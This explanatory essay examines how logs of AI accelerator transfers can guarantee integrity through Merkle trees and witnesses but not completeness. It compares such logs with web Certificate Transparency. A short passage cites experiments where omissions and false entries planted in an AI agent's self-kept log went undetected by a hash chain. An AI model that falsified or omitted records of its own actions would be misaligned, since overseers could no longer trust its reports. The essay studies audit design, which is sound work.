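# Integrity versus completeness in logs of physical chip transfers

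## What a log of chip transfers records, and the three properties it needs

A chip transfer log is a list of entries, each recording that a particular AI chip passed from one holder or place to another. The chips are accelerators, processors built for training and running AI models, and manufacturers usually sell them inside servers that hold several at a time. An authority can use the log to derive a registry, the current table of who holds which chip and where. Researchers have proposed such schemes since at least 2023, and some of them want a log that nobody can tamper with. The log also needs an entry for every transfer, and the entries must be true, but preventing tampering ensures neither.

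Export controls are the main reason governments want to know where accelerators are. An export licence is a government's permission to send a specified item to a specified recipient, and the United States requires one for advanced accelerators bound for many countries. Since 19 November 2026 it has also required one for shipments to or within Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying buyers headquartered in the US. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this requirement was added because of the risk of diversion, which is the movement of a chip to a holder or place that its authorisation does not allow. But a licence governs the sale, and diversion usually happens later. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that export controls rely on the ability to check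 end use after the sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. Malaysia has had this problem. At the start of December 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington to name the companies that import Nvidia's chips, because his officials lacked proper records of the customers, as The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported. He also wanted the list to include data centre operators, according to The Star's *US must list Nvidia chip importers in M'sia* (2026).

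A log of chip transfers could also help verify any future agreement between states to limit the training of very large models. Each state would want evidence that the others comply, and several schemes for producing it begin with locating the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres, because covert sites may be hard to detect, developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, and the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. It proposes establishing where the chips are on a starting date and monitoring them from then on. In the scheme proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), inspectors examine a random sample of a company's chips for traces of forbidden training. This requires a count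 of the company's chips, because the sample means little if the company owns chips that the inspectors don't know about.

### From the fab to the data centre

An accelerator starts as one of many dies on a silicon wafer in a fabrication plant, or fab. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen fabs worldwide that could work at 14 nanometres or finer in 2023, the range that efficient AI chips need, so a monitor could count their output with some confidence. The fab could log each wafer it ships but not each finished chip, because other firms cut the wafer into dies, package them and test them, and some dies fail. The packaging and test firm is the first that could log each working chip under its own serial number, and packaging and testing are less concentrated than fabrication.

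Chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD generally own neither kind of plant. They order the chips and sell them, often without having them on their premises. The designer could therefore record the sale, while the packaging firm or the carrier could record the movement, so the log's rules must specify which of these counts as a transfer.

A server builder then installs the accelerators, commonly eight to a server. It could record which chips it received and which server each one went into, which matters because later paperwork tends to describe servers. Distributors buy servers in bulk, and resellers buy from distributors. The seller, the buyer or both could log each sale, and a customs office could add an entry when the crate crosses a border. Most chips end up with a data centre operator. Shavit considers such operators well suited to reporting transfers, since high prices and heavy demands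 for power and cooling keep most of these chips in the hands of organisations. Operators also resell equipment, send it back for repair and scrap it, and each of these events would need its own entry.

The early entries are easier to obtain than the late ones. Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued before the 2024 US election that Washington could register new chips by dealing with two or three American vendors, since Nvidia and AMD held more than 95% of the market. It found no precedent for the US making two foreign organisations report a transfer between themselves, and it expected allies to object. The November 2026 rule is a small step towards requiring such reports. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, re-exporter or local transferor must report the transaction when a buyer in one of the five countries is exempt from the licence requirement because of its US headquarters.

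### One consignment and its entries

Suppose an American server builder obtains a licence to export 1,000 servers, each holding eight accelerators, to a data centre company in Malaysia that has no US parent. The builder sells the servers to a distributor, which delivers them to the buyer. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs seized 30 AI servers worth about that amount in October 2026. At the same price, roughly $400,000 per server, the licensed order would be worth about $400 million. If the log has one entry per chip per handover, moving the order's 8,000 chips from designer to builder, builder to distributor and distributor to buyer produces 24,000 entries.

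Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would log serial numbers, ownership history, declared end use and any transfers across organisations or borders. A working entry would add some cryptography. A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data in such a way that any change to the data yields, for all practical purposes, a different string. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The entry for one chip's last handover might then look like this:

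| Field | Content | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Serial numbers of the accelerator and of its server | The number belongs to a different chip |
| Parties | Distributor as sender, Malaysian company as receiver | The receiver exists only on paper |
| Places and date | Warehouse, data centre address, day of handover | The crate went somewhere else |
| Authority | Number of the export licence | The licence covers other goods |
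| Declared use | Computing services for local firms | The buyer means to resell |
| Signatures | One from each party | A party signed for a crate it had not opened |
| Hashes | Of the invoice and the shipping papers | The papers were false before anyone hashed them |

The top row depends on binding, the link between an identifier in the log and one physical chip. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, treat as an open question how to give every chip a unique physical identifier cheaply and without damaging the chip. A chip with its own secret key could also sign the log entry.

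### Completeness, accuracy and integrity

Let R be the set of transfers that took place and L the set of transfers that the log records.

- **Completeness** means R ⊆ L: every transfer that took place has an entry.
- **Accuracy** means L ⊆ R: every entry describes a transfer that took place as stated, of the chip it names.
- **Integrity** means that every earlier version of the log is a prefix of every later one. The later version begins with the same entries in the same order, and anything new comes after them.

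Only the first two definitions mention R. Anyone with two versions of a log can test integrity by comparing them. A Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes, makes the comparison quick even for very large logs. Completeness and accuracy depend on events in warehouses and data centres, which computation on the log cannot reveal.

Applying these definitions requires two rules. Reports take time, so a regulator would set a reporting deadline and leave out of R any transfer whose deadline has not passed. Honest clerks also make mistakes, but erasing an entry would violate integrity, so a wrong entry is corrected by appending another that withdraws it. L then contains only the transfers stated in entries that nobody has withdrawn.

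Any of the properties can fail while the other two hold, as the Malaysian consignment makes plain.

*Completeness fails.* The log correctly records the arrival of all 8,000 chips. A year later the buyer sells ten servers to a company in another country and doesn't report the sale. Every entry in the log is still true and unaltered, but R now contains 80 transfers that L lacks, and the registry still lists all 8,000 chips as being in Malaysia.

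*Accuracy fails.* The buyer reports selling ten servers to a sister company across town, perhaps for accounting reasons, but the servers never leave their racks. Every real transfer has an entry and the log has only grown, but L also contains 80 transfers that never happened.

*Integrity fails.* A clerk enters the wrong receiver for one server, withdraws the entries the next morning and appends correct ones. Some weeks later, the log's operator deletes the mistaken entries and their withdrawals to tidy up. The deletion doesn't change L, so the log is still complete and accurate. But last month's copy is no longer a prefix of today's log, and an investigator can no longer find out who first named the wrong receiver, or when.

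A lie about a shipment's destination makes the log both inaccurate and incomplete. If the distributor records delivery of ten servers to the Malaysian buyer but ships them elsewhere, L contains 80 transfers that did not happen and omits the 80 that did. False paperwork can also keep a shipment out of a chip log. The smugglers behind the October seizure had declared their servers as electric components, Fortune reported, and a customs record of electric components gives nobody a reason to look for a matching chip entry.

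In practice a regulator would accept an imperfect log. The share of real transfers that have entries is |R ∩ L| / |R|, and the share of entries that are true is |R ∩ L| / |L|. With 99% completeness on the final handover, the log would miss 80 of the 8,000 chips, or ten servers' worth. The share of true entries is much easier to estimate, because an auditor can draw entries at random and investigate each one but can't draw transfers that were never logged.

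### What the registry proposals secure and what they assume

Shavit gives the most thought to completeness. The proposed "chip owner directory" is based on a count of the fabs' output. Wafers and dies then travel under a chain of custody, and the most recent holder is responsible for any that go missing, so each holder has a reason to document the next handover. When a chip reaches its final owner, the directory links its ID to that owner. Inspectors test the directory's accuracy with the same random sampling they use to look for forbidden training. Shavit assumes the directory's integrity, saying it is to be "trusted by all potential Verifiers and Provers", meaning both the inspecting and the inspected parties, but does not say what would earn that trust. Resale looks like the weaker part of the design, because the directory then relies on owners to report it. Sampling and data centre inspections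 check those reports, and an owner who claims to have lost a large number of chips faces an investigation.

A log may also miss chips that left the factory before any log existed. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that vendors had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, and that governments might be unable to locate some of them. Shavit would also allow an exemption for individual buyers as long as they account for a small fraction of chips. A log could therefore contain everything its rules require and still omit a good deal of hardware.

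Sastry and colleagues sketch an international registry in which producers, sellers and resellers report transfers to a ledger, which auditors then use to detect diversion and assign liability for it. The ledger is complete only if people obey the duty to report, and a reseller who diverts servers is already breaking the law and has little reason to report it. Sastry and colleagues also consider "ghost chips", which are missing from the ledger from the time they are made. They think these are unlikely because a fab anywhere near the state of the art is enormously difficult to build, and monitors could put instruments on an existing fab's equipment or look for undeclared purchases of materials. Their sketch doesn't settle how to ensure the ledger's own integrity, which auditors have to assume when they use it.

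The forum proposal *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* says a non-profit registrar should keep an "accurate and up-to-date" register of the creation, rental and destruction of chips, as well as changes of ownership. Any such log should include creation and destruction, since otherwise it would go on listing scrapped chips. Rental need not involve a physical transfer, because a customer abroad can use an accelerator over a network while the chip stays in its rack. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, presented the November rule as a way to close that route around the restrictions. A log of physical transfers could have all three properties and still not record this kind of rental.

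Al Ramiah and colleagues use the strongest wording, calling for a "centralized, tamper-proof registry" of ownership, transfers, location and declared purpose, with a cryptographic identifier for each chip from the point of manufacture. Taken literally, "tamper-proof" covers only integrity. A tamper-proof registry could still miss an unreported resale or preserve a false report. In one place they blur the distinction between the properties, suggesting that serial numbers be put on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, "ensuring that registered chips are verifiably tracked across jurisdictions". A blockchain can preserve what the parties reported at each border, but somebody still has to confirm that the chip crossed it. The rest of their framework provides for this. Customs officers would seize undeclared hardware, inspectors would compare the registry with fab output and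 shipping documents, and certified auditors would visit the data centres. They write that chain-of-custody systems "risk becoming symbolic rather than operational" without routine and credible checks of this kind.

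## How a Merkle log proves that recorded entries were not altered

Without a way to check, anyone who relies on a chip registry has to trust its operator not to alter old entries. Web engineers had the same problem with certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity to a browser. They built Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that can only grow. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021; RFC 9162) sets out the hashing and proofs in full. It notes that the mechanism would work for any binary data, so a chip log could use the same Merkle tree. The mechanism is still in use, and *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) keeps it in a proposed redesign of web certificates.

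### Building the tree

Take a small log with eight entries, d0 to d7, one for each accelerator in a server that the distributor has delivered to the Malaysian buyer. The distributor reported six of the chips on Monday and the other two on Tuesday. Let H be SHA-256, a standard hash function with a 32-byte output, and let ‖ mean joining two pieces of data end to end. The operator builds the tree from the bottom up:

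1. Hash each entry with a 00 byte in front, so that h0 = H(00 ‖ d0) and so on up to h7. These are the leaf hashes.
2. Hash neighbouring leaf hashes in pairs with a 01 byte in front, so that h01 = H(01 ‖ h0 ‖ h1). This gives h01, h23, h45 and h67.
3. Pair those in the same way to get h0123 and h4567.
4. Compute the top hash, T8 = H(01 ‖ h0123 ‖ h4567).

```
                        T8
                /                \
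          h0123                    h4567
         /     \                  /     \
      h01       h23            h45       h67
     /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
    h0   h1   h2   h3        h4   h5   h6   h7
    |    |    |    |         |    |    |    |
    d0   d1   d2   d3        d4   d5   d6   d7
```

Without the 00 and 01 bytes, someone could forge a log entry by presenting the 64 bytes h4 ‖ h5 as one. The forged entry's hash would equal h45, so the operator's tree would appear to contain it.

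If the number of entries isn't a power of two, the operator splits the list at the largest power of two below that number. Monday's six entries split into four and two, so the top hash was T6 = H(01 ‖ h0123 ‖ h45).

The operator then signs the top hash together with the number of entries and the time, so it cannot later deny having issued that hash. According to transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, a guide from developers of such logs, a person who saves a top hash can later recompute it from the full list of entries to check whether anything has changed.

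### Proving that an entry is in the log

Suppose an auditor has a copy of d5 and the signed top hash T8, and wants to know whether the log contains d5. The operator sends three hashes: h4, h67 and h0123. The auditor computes

- h5 = H(00 ‖ d5)
- h45 = H(01 ‖ h4 ‖ h5)
- h4567 = H(01 ‖ h45 ‖ h67)
- H(01 ‖ h0123 ‖ h4567)

and compares the last value with T8. If they match, d5 is in the tree, because producing T8 from a different entry would require breaking the hash function. The entry's position shows the auditor which side each hash goes on. Position 5 is 101 in binary, and reading the digits from the right, a 1 puts the operator's hash on the left and a 0 puts it on the right. The auditor does all this without seeing the other seven entries, which would suit firms that want to keep their customers private.

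An inclusion proof needs at most one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. Ten million is less than 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million), so a proof for a log with ten million entries needs at most 24 hashes of 32 bytes, or 768 bytes. A larger log, run by the web certificate issuer Let's Encrypt, closed with 144,660,325 entries, and a proof for any of them needs at most 28 hashes.

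### Proving that the log has only grown

An auditor who saved T6 on Monday and received T8 on Tuesday can check that Monday's log is a prefix of Tuesday's, as integrity requires, without downloading either version. The operator sends h45, h67 and h0123, and the auditor makes two calculations:

- H(01 ‖ h0123 ‖ h45), which should equal T6
- H(01 ‖ h0123 ‖ H(01 ‖ h45 ‖ h67)), which should equal T8

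Both calculations use the same h0123 and h45, which commit to entries d0 to d5 in order. If both results match, Tuesday's log begins with exactly Monday's six entries. Laurie and colleagues call this a consistency proof and show that it needs at most one more hash than the tree has levels. For a log of ten million entries, that is at most 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

### When the operator edits, deletes or backdates an entry

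Suppose the operator changes the receiver named in d5. Then h5, h45, h4567 and the top hash all change. If the operator keeps using the old top hash, T8, the inclusion proof for the altered entry fails. If it signs a new one instead, anyone who saved T8 now has two different top hashes for a log of eight entries, both signed by the operator, which proves that it signed two versions of the log.

Deleting d2 moves every later entry up one place and changes the tree from h23 upwards. Even if the operator then added entries until the log was longer than before, it couldn't produce a consistency proof starting from T8. The operator could instead keep the leaf hash h2 but stop handing out the entry behind it. Every top hash would then stay the same, and the proofs for other entries would still work. Trillian's *Transparent Logging*, a guide to open-source software for running such logs, points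 out that anyone who downloads the log's contents would notice the gap. Somebody therefore has to download the contents regularly to catch a missing entry.

Even an honest operator can't repair a damaged tree. IPng, which runs certificate logs, found in 2025 that a software bug had put incorrect data at two entries in one of its trees. It retired the log on 8 September and replaced it with a new one. The operator of a chip log can correct an entry that names the wrong receiver by appending a withdrawal, but may have to start a new log if the error is in the tree.

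An operator can backdate an entry in two ways. Inserting it among the old entries changes the prefix, so the consistency proof fails. The operator can also append it with an old date, which passes the consistency check because RFC 9162 doesn't require entries to be in chronological order. The entry's position then shows that it was added late, though a late but honest report would look much the same. If the signed top hash of 1 March covers 5,000 entries, then entry number 5,200 was not in the log when that hash was signed, whatever date it carries.

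A chip log should therefore record the date of the handover separately from the date the operator added the entry. *Notarized Agents* (2026), a design for logging what AI agents do, uses this separation to deal with stolen keys. A thief who signs a false statement with a stolen key can put any date in it but can't choose when the operator adds it to the log. The operator could still lie about when the entry was added, unless somebody else has signed and dated the log's top hash.

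All of these checks need an earlier top hash for comparison. If nobody outside the operator's office has saved one, the operator can alter any entry, rebuild the tree and sign the result.

### Split views and witnesses

Saved top hashes don't help if the operator has shown different people different logs from the start, which is called a split view. For example, a reseller might bribe the operator of the chip log to hide a sale from the regulator. The buyer abroad wants evidence that its purchase is on record, so the operator shows it a version that includes the sale, with a valid inclusion proof, and shows the regulator a version without the sale. The operator only ever adds entries to each version, so both pass every consistency check. Laurie and colleagues concede that a log that presents split views can get around their auditing methods, and that users must therefore treat it as a trusted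 third party.

The buyer and the regulator could expose the operator by comparing their top hashes. If the two hashes cover the same number of entries but differ, the operator's signatures on them prove its misconduct. If they cover different numbers of entries, the buyer or the regulator can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the operator cannot supply. But the buyer and the regulator may never meet, and the buyer may not want to.

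Witnesses make the comparison routine. A witness is an outside party that remembers the last top hash it signed for a log. When the operator sends a new top hash, the witness requires a consistency proof from the old one and checks it before adding its signature. *tlog cosignature* specifies a signature format that includes the time, so the witness also attests that this was the largest consistent version it had seen by then. This settles most disputes about backdating. Users refuse any top hash that doesn't carry enough witness signatures.

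A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum (2022), a project that develops transparency logs, explained that a witness's signature doesn't rule out split views. It means only that nobody has presented one to that witness. Users therefore need signatures from several witnesses. With fifteen witnesses and a threshold of five signatures, the operator could show one version of the log to five honest witnesses and another version to five more, and collect enough signatures for both. With a threshold of ten, any two groups of ten share at least five members, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both versions.

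The existing witness network is fairly small. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians around the world hold fifteen purpose-built witness devices. One team operates all of them, and it says the system would be stronger with more independent organisations. A chip log could probably find some, since the US Commerce Department, the Malaysian trade ministry, a chip designer and a rival state would all have reasons to watch the operator. Their interests differ enough that they seem unlikely to cooperate secretly. A witness works only with hashes and entry counts, so it would not need to see confidential sales data, but it also can't detect that an entry is false.

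### Between submission and inclusion

A busy log can't always add an entry to the tree at once, so a certificate log first returns a receipt, the operator's signed promise to include the entry within a fixed time. RFC 9162 lets each operator choose that time when it sets up the log. No inclusion proof exists for the entry until it is in the tree. After that time has passed, the submitter can ask for a proof, and if the operator fails to produce one, the receipt is evidence that the operator broke its promise.

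The delay can be twice the promised time, because the operator may also answer requests with a top hash that is itself that old. If a chip log promised to include entries within a day, a regulator might not see an entry for two days, which is more than enough time for a crate of servers to reach another continent.

Chip logs could do without promises to add entries later. Trillian describes logs that return only inclusion proofs, which are simpler to monitor but must reject submissions when their storage fails. Valsorda, one of the engineers behind *Merkle Tree Certificates*, notes that users of newer logs check inclusion proofs instead of promises. Transferring chips is slow compared with issuing web certificates, so a distributor could reasonably keep each crate in the warehouse until the log returns the proofs.

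A software experiment shows why it is worth recording an action before taking it. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a system that decides whether AI agents may take certain actions. It stores its decisions in a hash chain, a list in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. Normally it saves each decision before announcing it, and in 70 runs with deliberate faults, no announced decision was missing from the chain. Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed decisions before they were safely on disk, and crashed it. Five such runs lost seven decisions that users had already received. Every chain still passed verification, because a chain that loses only its newest entries is still valid. Shaw found the losses by comparing the chain with the users' own list of requests.

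Recording first also has the drawback that some recorded actions are never completed. In the 70 normal runs, the system recorded 287 decisions that never reached a user. A distributor that logs a handover before releasing the crate will sometimes log one that doesn't happen, and must then withdraw the entry to keep the log accurate.

### Proving that the log has no entry

Suppose an investigator who has only a chip's serial number asks the operator for every entry about that chip, receives three, and verifies an inclusion proof for each. The log could still contain a fourth. *Notarized Agents* describes the same weakness in its own design, where an operator who returns ten records when twenty exist passes every check on the ten. An ordinary log keeps entries in order of arrival, so the fourth could be anywhere, and the investigator would have to download the whole log to rule it out.

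*Verifiable Data Structures* (Eijdenberg, Laurie and Cutter, 2015) describes a tree that avoids this, called a sparse Merkle tree. It has 2²⁵⁶ leaves, one for every possible SHA-256 output, and the hash of a chip's serial number determines which leaf belongs to that chip. No computer could store so many leaves, but nearly all of them are empty. Empty leaves all have the same hash, so the parents of two empty leaves also all have the same hash, and so on up the tree. The operator can compute these hashes once and reuse them for every empty region.

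The operator proves that a serial number has no entry by showing that its leaf is empty. The investigator starts with the known hash of an empty leaf, combines it with 256 neighbouring hashes, one per level, and checks that the result matches the signed top hash. For a registry of ten million chips, the operator would typically have to send only about two dozen of those neighbouring hashes, because the others would be the known values for empty regions. *Wrapless* (2025), a design for lending on the Bitcoin network, uses the same kind of proof.

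A chip registry fits this structure well. Each chip's serial number is the key, and its current holder and location are the value stored at the leaf. Eijdenberg and colleagues would build such a table by replaying an ordinary log from the beginning, so that any auditor with a copy of the log can repeat the work. They would also publish the table's top hashes in a second log. Otherwise an operator could change a chip's recorded holder during an inspection and then change it back.

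An absence proof is easy to misread. If the registry has no entry for a serial number, the chip may have left the factory before the log began, its maker may never have registered it, or somebody may have put a false number on it. For a registered chip, an investigator can get proof that an entry places it in Malaysia and that no later entry exists, but the chip could have left Malaysia a year ago without anyone reporting it. The proof is more useful to an inspector who has the chip in hand. If its number has no entry, either the log is missing a chip or the number is false, and both possibilities deserve investigation.

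### Two worlds with the same log

The checks so far start from an entry, a receipt, a serial number or a saved top hash. An unreported sale adds nothing to the log that these checks could detect. For example, suppose the Malaysian order has arrived, with 24,000 transfers correctly logged. Over the following year, the buyer could keep all 1,000 servers, or it could sell ten of them to a company abroad without either side reporting the sale.

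| | Buyer keeps every server | Buyer secretly sells ten |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers that took place | 24,000 | 24,080 |
| Entries in the log | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Top hash | Same | Same |
| Inclusion and consistency proofs | Valid | Valid, and identical |
| Proof that no later entry exists for the ten servers | Valid | Valid, and identical |
| Chips in Malaysia according to the registry | 8,000 | 8,000 |
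| Chips actually in Malaysia | 8,000 | 7,920 |

The operator receives the same entries in the same order whether or not the secret sale happened, so it computes the same leaf hashes, top hash and proofs. Any completeness test that uses only the log must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong in one of them, because the log is complete only if the sale did not happen.

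*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves a general form of this argument. It calls a rule sound if the rule never confirms a false claim or rejects a true one. If the records could be the same whether a claim is true or false, a sound rule has to leave the claim undecided. Signatures, hash chains and outside witnesses don't change this if they cover only what the audited party chose to submit. The proof concerns logs that the audited party keeps itself, but a chip log run by a neutral operator would have the same problem, because the operator depends on what buyers and sellers submit. Requiring both parties' signatures doesn't help either, because neither party to a secret sale will submit anything.

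An experiment that Zhao and colleagues cite fits the theory. Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an AI agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

A single unreported transfer disproves completeness, so finding one of the ten servers abroad would be enough. Confirming completeness is much harder because it requires independent records that would have revealed any unreported sale. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues note that financial auditors test separately whether recorded events happened and whether all events were recorded, and that for the second test they start from outside sources and trace them into the books.

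### What integrity is worth to an investigator

Suppose customs officers in another country find one of the ten servers two years after the sale. The log contains the Malaysian buyer's signature for that server and the date on which the operator added the entry. The buyer can't change the entry to name a different receiver. If it produces an invoice, investigators can check it against the hash in the entry. If it claims that it reported the resale, it should have an inclusion proof or at least a receipt. The server may have been stolen, but the buyer would then have to explain why it never reported the theft.

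The buyer might also say that somebody stole its signing key. *Notarized Agents* has a rule that would limit this excuse. Once a key's owner reports it stolen, the system rejects new entries signed with it, while earlier entries stay valid. A company therefore can't invalidate a two-year-old statement by reporting a theft today. A thief could still have used the key before the owner noticed, so a court would also need to look at other evidence.

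Sastry and colleagues want auditors to use a chip ledger to assign liability for diversion, and integrity helps most with this task. Once an investigation begins, the people involved have strong reasons to change old records, and a corrupt registry official might help them. Witnesses who hold earlier top hashes would expose any such change. Even a false entry is useful to a prosecutor, because it shows who made the false statement and when. So a chip log should probably accept reports that look odd or incomplete, as long as someone has signed them. The Trillian project gives similar advice for certificate logs, comparing a log to an observatory rather than a police officer.

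transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* compares a log to the security cameras in a shop. If nobody watches the footage, a theft may go unnoticed until the next stock count, and the recording then serves only to work out how it happened. The comparison is a little generous to a chip log, since a camera records thieves whether they like it or not.

A top hash can show that a copy of the log is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct the entries from the hash. In *Merkle Tree Certificates*, some of the parties that co-sign a log may also keep a full copy. A chip log would need several full copies outside the operator's control, because the operator could otherwise destroy the entries before a case came to court.

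## Why web certificates get logged and chip transfers may not

A certificate log, like a chip log, cannot show that an entry was never submitted. A certificate authority, an organisation that issues certificates to websites, could sign a certificate without sending it to any log, and no Merkle proof would expose the omission. The public logs are still close to complete because the major browsers reject certificates that lack evidence of logging, which leaves an unlogged certificate with little use.

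### How browsers enforce logging

For most certificates, the evidence is a set of signed receipts from the logs. The authority sends the logs a precertificate, a draft that browsers won't accept, and embeds the receipts in the final certificate. The browser checks them before loading the page. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires receipts from two logs for certificates that last up to 180 days and from three for those that last longer, and at least two different organisations must run those logs. Apple set the same numbers in April 2021, according to *Apple's Next CT Policy Update*. Keeler (2025) announced Firefox's desktop rule in February 2025, in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, and Mozilla's *Firefox for Android Release Notes* (2025) reported its extension to phones that November.

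Just after Apple began to require a third receipt for longer-lived certificates, the certificate authority GlobalSign issued some with only two. Connections to the affected sites failed, so it didn't take an audit to find the omission. GlobalSign learned of its mistake two days after the rule took effect, according to its *Certificates non-compliant with Apple Certificate Transparency Policy* (2021).

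For years, authorities could issue unlogged certificates without breaking Google's rules. Some of DigiCert's customers asked for them because logging the domain names would have revealed a new brand or details of an internal network, and they accepted the browser warnings. DigiCert (2026) withdrew the option on 1 June 2026. Two weeks later, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) began requiring authorities to log every precertificate before issuing the matching certificate. An authority that doesn't may be removed from Chrome's list of trusted authorities. Companies can still run private authorities for their own networks without logging any certificates.

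Let R be the certificates that authorities have issued, L those in the logs, and U those that browsers accept. Completeness as defined for chips would require R ⊆ L, but browsers' refusal of certificates without receipts ensures only the weaker property U ⊆ L. A criminal might persuade an authority to sign an unlogged certificate for a bank's domain, but couldn't use it to deceive anyone whose browser checks for receipts. The weaker property is enough for web users because they only need protection from certificates that their browsers would accept.

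Even U ⊆ L holds only if logs include every certificate they sign receipts for, since browsers generally check the signatures on the receipts but not the tree. Keeler counts it as an advantage that Firefox doesn't "have to do the complicated Merkle tree stuff". Two dishonest log operators could therefore sign receipts for a certificate and never add it to their logs. In the discussion after Keeler's announcement, Pierre Barre, who had written software for such logs, suggested that logs check one another. A log that receives a certificate with receipts from two other logs could confirm that both trees contain it. The dishonest operators would then have to keep the certificate away from every honest operator indefinitely.

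### Certificates made from log entries

Merkle Tree Certificates close this gap by making logging part of issuance. In the design by Benjamin and colleagues, each authority keeps a log of everything it issues. To issue a certificate, the authority adds an entry with the website's details and signs the new top hash, and that signature certifies every entry in the tree. Witnesses check the log and add their own signatures, called cosignatures. The website then receives its details, an inclusion proof and the signatures, which together form the certificate. An authority that skips the log has no inclusion proof to give the website. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes it as impossible to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree.

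The engineers mainly wanted to keep certificates small. A common signature today takes 64 bytes, while one that resists quantum computers takes 2,420 bytes under the ML-DSA-44 standard. An ordinary certificate with two receipts needs at least three signatures, which would take 7,260 bytes under that standard. Merkle Tree Certificates also come in a smaller form with no signatures, for browsers that have already downloaded and checked a recent part of the tree.

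The design is close to public use. The standards group had reached revision 08 of its draft by 1 November 2026 (IETF, *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)*). Chrome has been testing the certificates on real traffic, with ordinary ones as a backup. The internet company Cloudflare plans to issue them in production in the first quarter of 2027 (Zorz, 2026, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*). Let's Encrypt has a contract worth more than €1 million to build its own system by the end of 2027 (Let's Encrypt, 2026). Apple has also committed to the format, with rules on three cosignatures and seven-day validity (Ivezic, 2026, *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*).

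### Domain owners as monitors

A complete log can still contain false entries. If an attacker tricks an authority into issuing a certificate for a bank's domain, the logs will accept it. But the entry names the domain, and the bank knows which certificates it ordered. Google's *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* explains that site operators can use the logs to find certificates they never authorised. The attacker must therefore either leave the certificate unlogged, in which case browsers reject it, or log it where the bank can see it. Browser enforcement keeps the logs complete, and domain owners help check the accuracy of entries using knowledge that isn't in the logs.

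The owners, or companies that monitor for them, have to check every relevant log. When some operators adopted a new interface for reading logs, Chrome kept requiring one receipt from a log with the old interface. DeBlasio (2025) explains in *Discussion* that monitors that couldn't yet read the new interface would otherwise have missed certificates that appeared only in logs using it.

### Why the same pressure is missing for chips

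An accelerator needs electricity, cooling and software, none of which depends on a log entry. If the Malaysian buyer secretly sells ten of its servers, the new owner can train models on them at full speed. A website needs every visitor's browser to accept its certificate, but the new owner can run the servers without any outsider's approval. Cloud customers could perhaps refuse to rent unregistered accelerators, but that would not affect an owner who uses the chips for its own work.

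The parties' incentives also differ. A website owner orders a certificate so that visitors can connect, and the certificate authority wants to sell one that works, so both want the logging to succeed. In an illicit chip sale, a log entry would identify both parties to investigators. If the sale isn't logged, the seller keeps its profit and the buyer keeps hardware it could not have obtained lawfully.

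Diversion harms the government whose export controls it defeats, but that government takes no part in the deal. Unlike a bank, which knows which certificates it ordered, the government doesn't know in advance which sales to expect. A legitimate company could watch a chip log for entries that falsely name it as a receiver, which would expose smugglers who use a real firm's name. But a front company would not complain about being named.

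Web certificates also expire, which eventually removes those issued before logging was required. According to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome's general logging rule covers certificates dated after 30 April 2018, and older ones have long since expired. Accelerators have no expiry date, and those sold before a chip log begins could stay useful for years.

The most awkward difference is who controls the check. A browser runs on the computer of the person a forged certificate would deceive, who has no reason to disable the check. Google can therefore be lenient, and Chrome stops enforcing the logging rule if it has gone 70 days without security updates or a fresh list of logs. A check inside an accelerator would run on the smuggler's own hardware. If it lapsed after 70 days offline, the smuggler could disable it by keeping the server disconnected for that long.

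A few browser makers were able to impose logging on every public certificate authority, and Nvidia and AMD hold a similar position in the chip market. They could make an unrecorded chip less useful by attaching conditions to their services or to the chip itself.

### Making an unrecorded chip less useful

| Measure | What is checked | What an unlogged holder loses | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty and support | The vendor looks up the serial number; the chip checks nothing | Repairs, replacements and advice | Possible as soon as a registry exists |
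| Driver updates | The vendor's website or the chip's firmware looks for proof of registration | New features and security fixes | Website check is simple; firmware check needs development |
| Activation | Firmware looks for a signed message confirming a logged transfer | All use until activation | Familiar from phones; accelerators would need new firmware |
| Time-limited licence | Firmware or special circuits check a signed licence and its remaining allowance | Most or all use once the allowance runs out | Firmware version feasible soon; hardened version needs years of research |
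| Region lock | Firmware compares the chip's location with a permitted area | Use outside that area | Depends on reliable location verification |

Refusing warranty service would be the easiest measure and probably the weakest. If 5% of accelerators fail each year, losing the warranty on a $400,000 server would cost the holder at most about $20,000 a year, and a smuggler can allow for that in the price. Independent workshops might also do some of the repairs.

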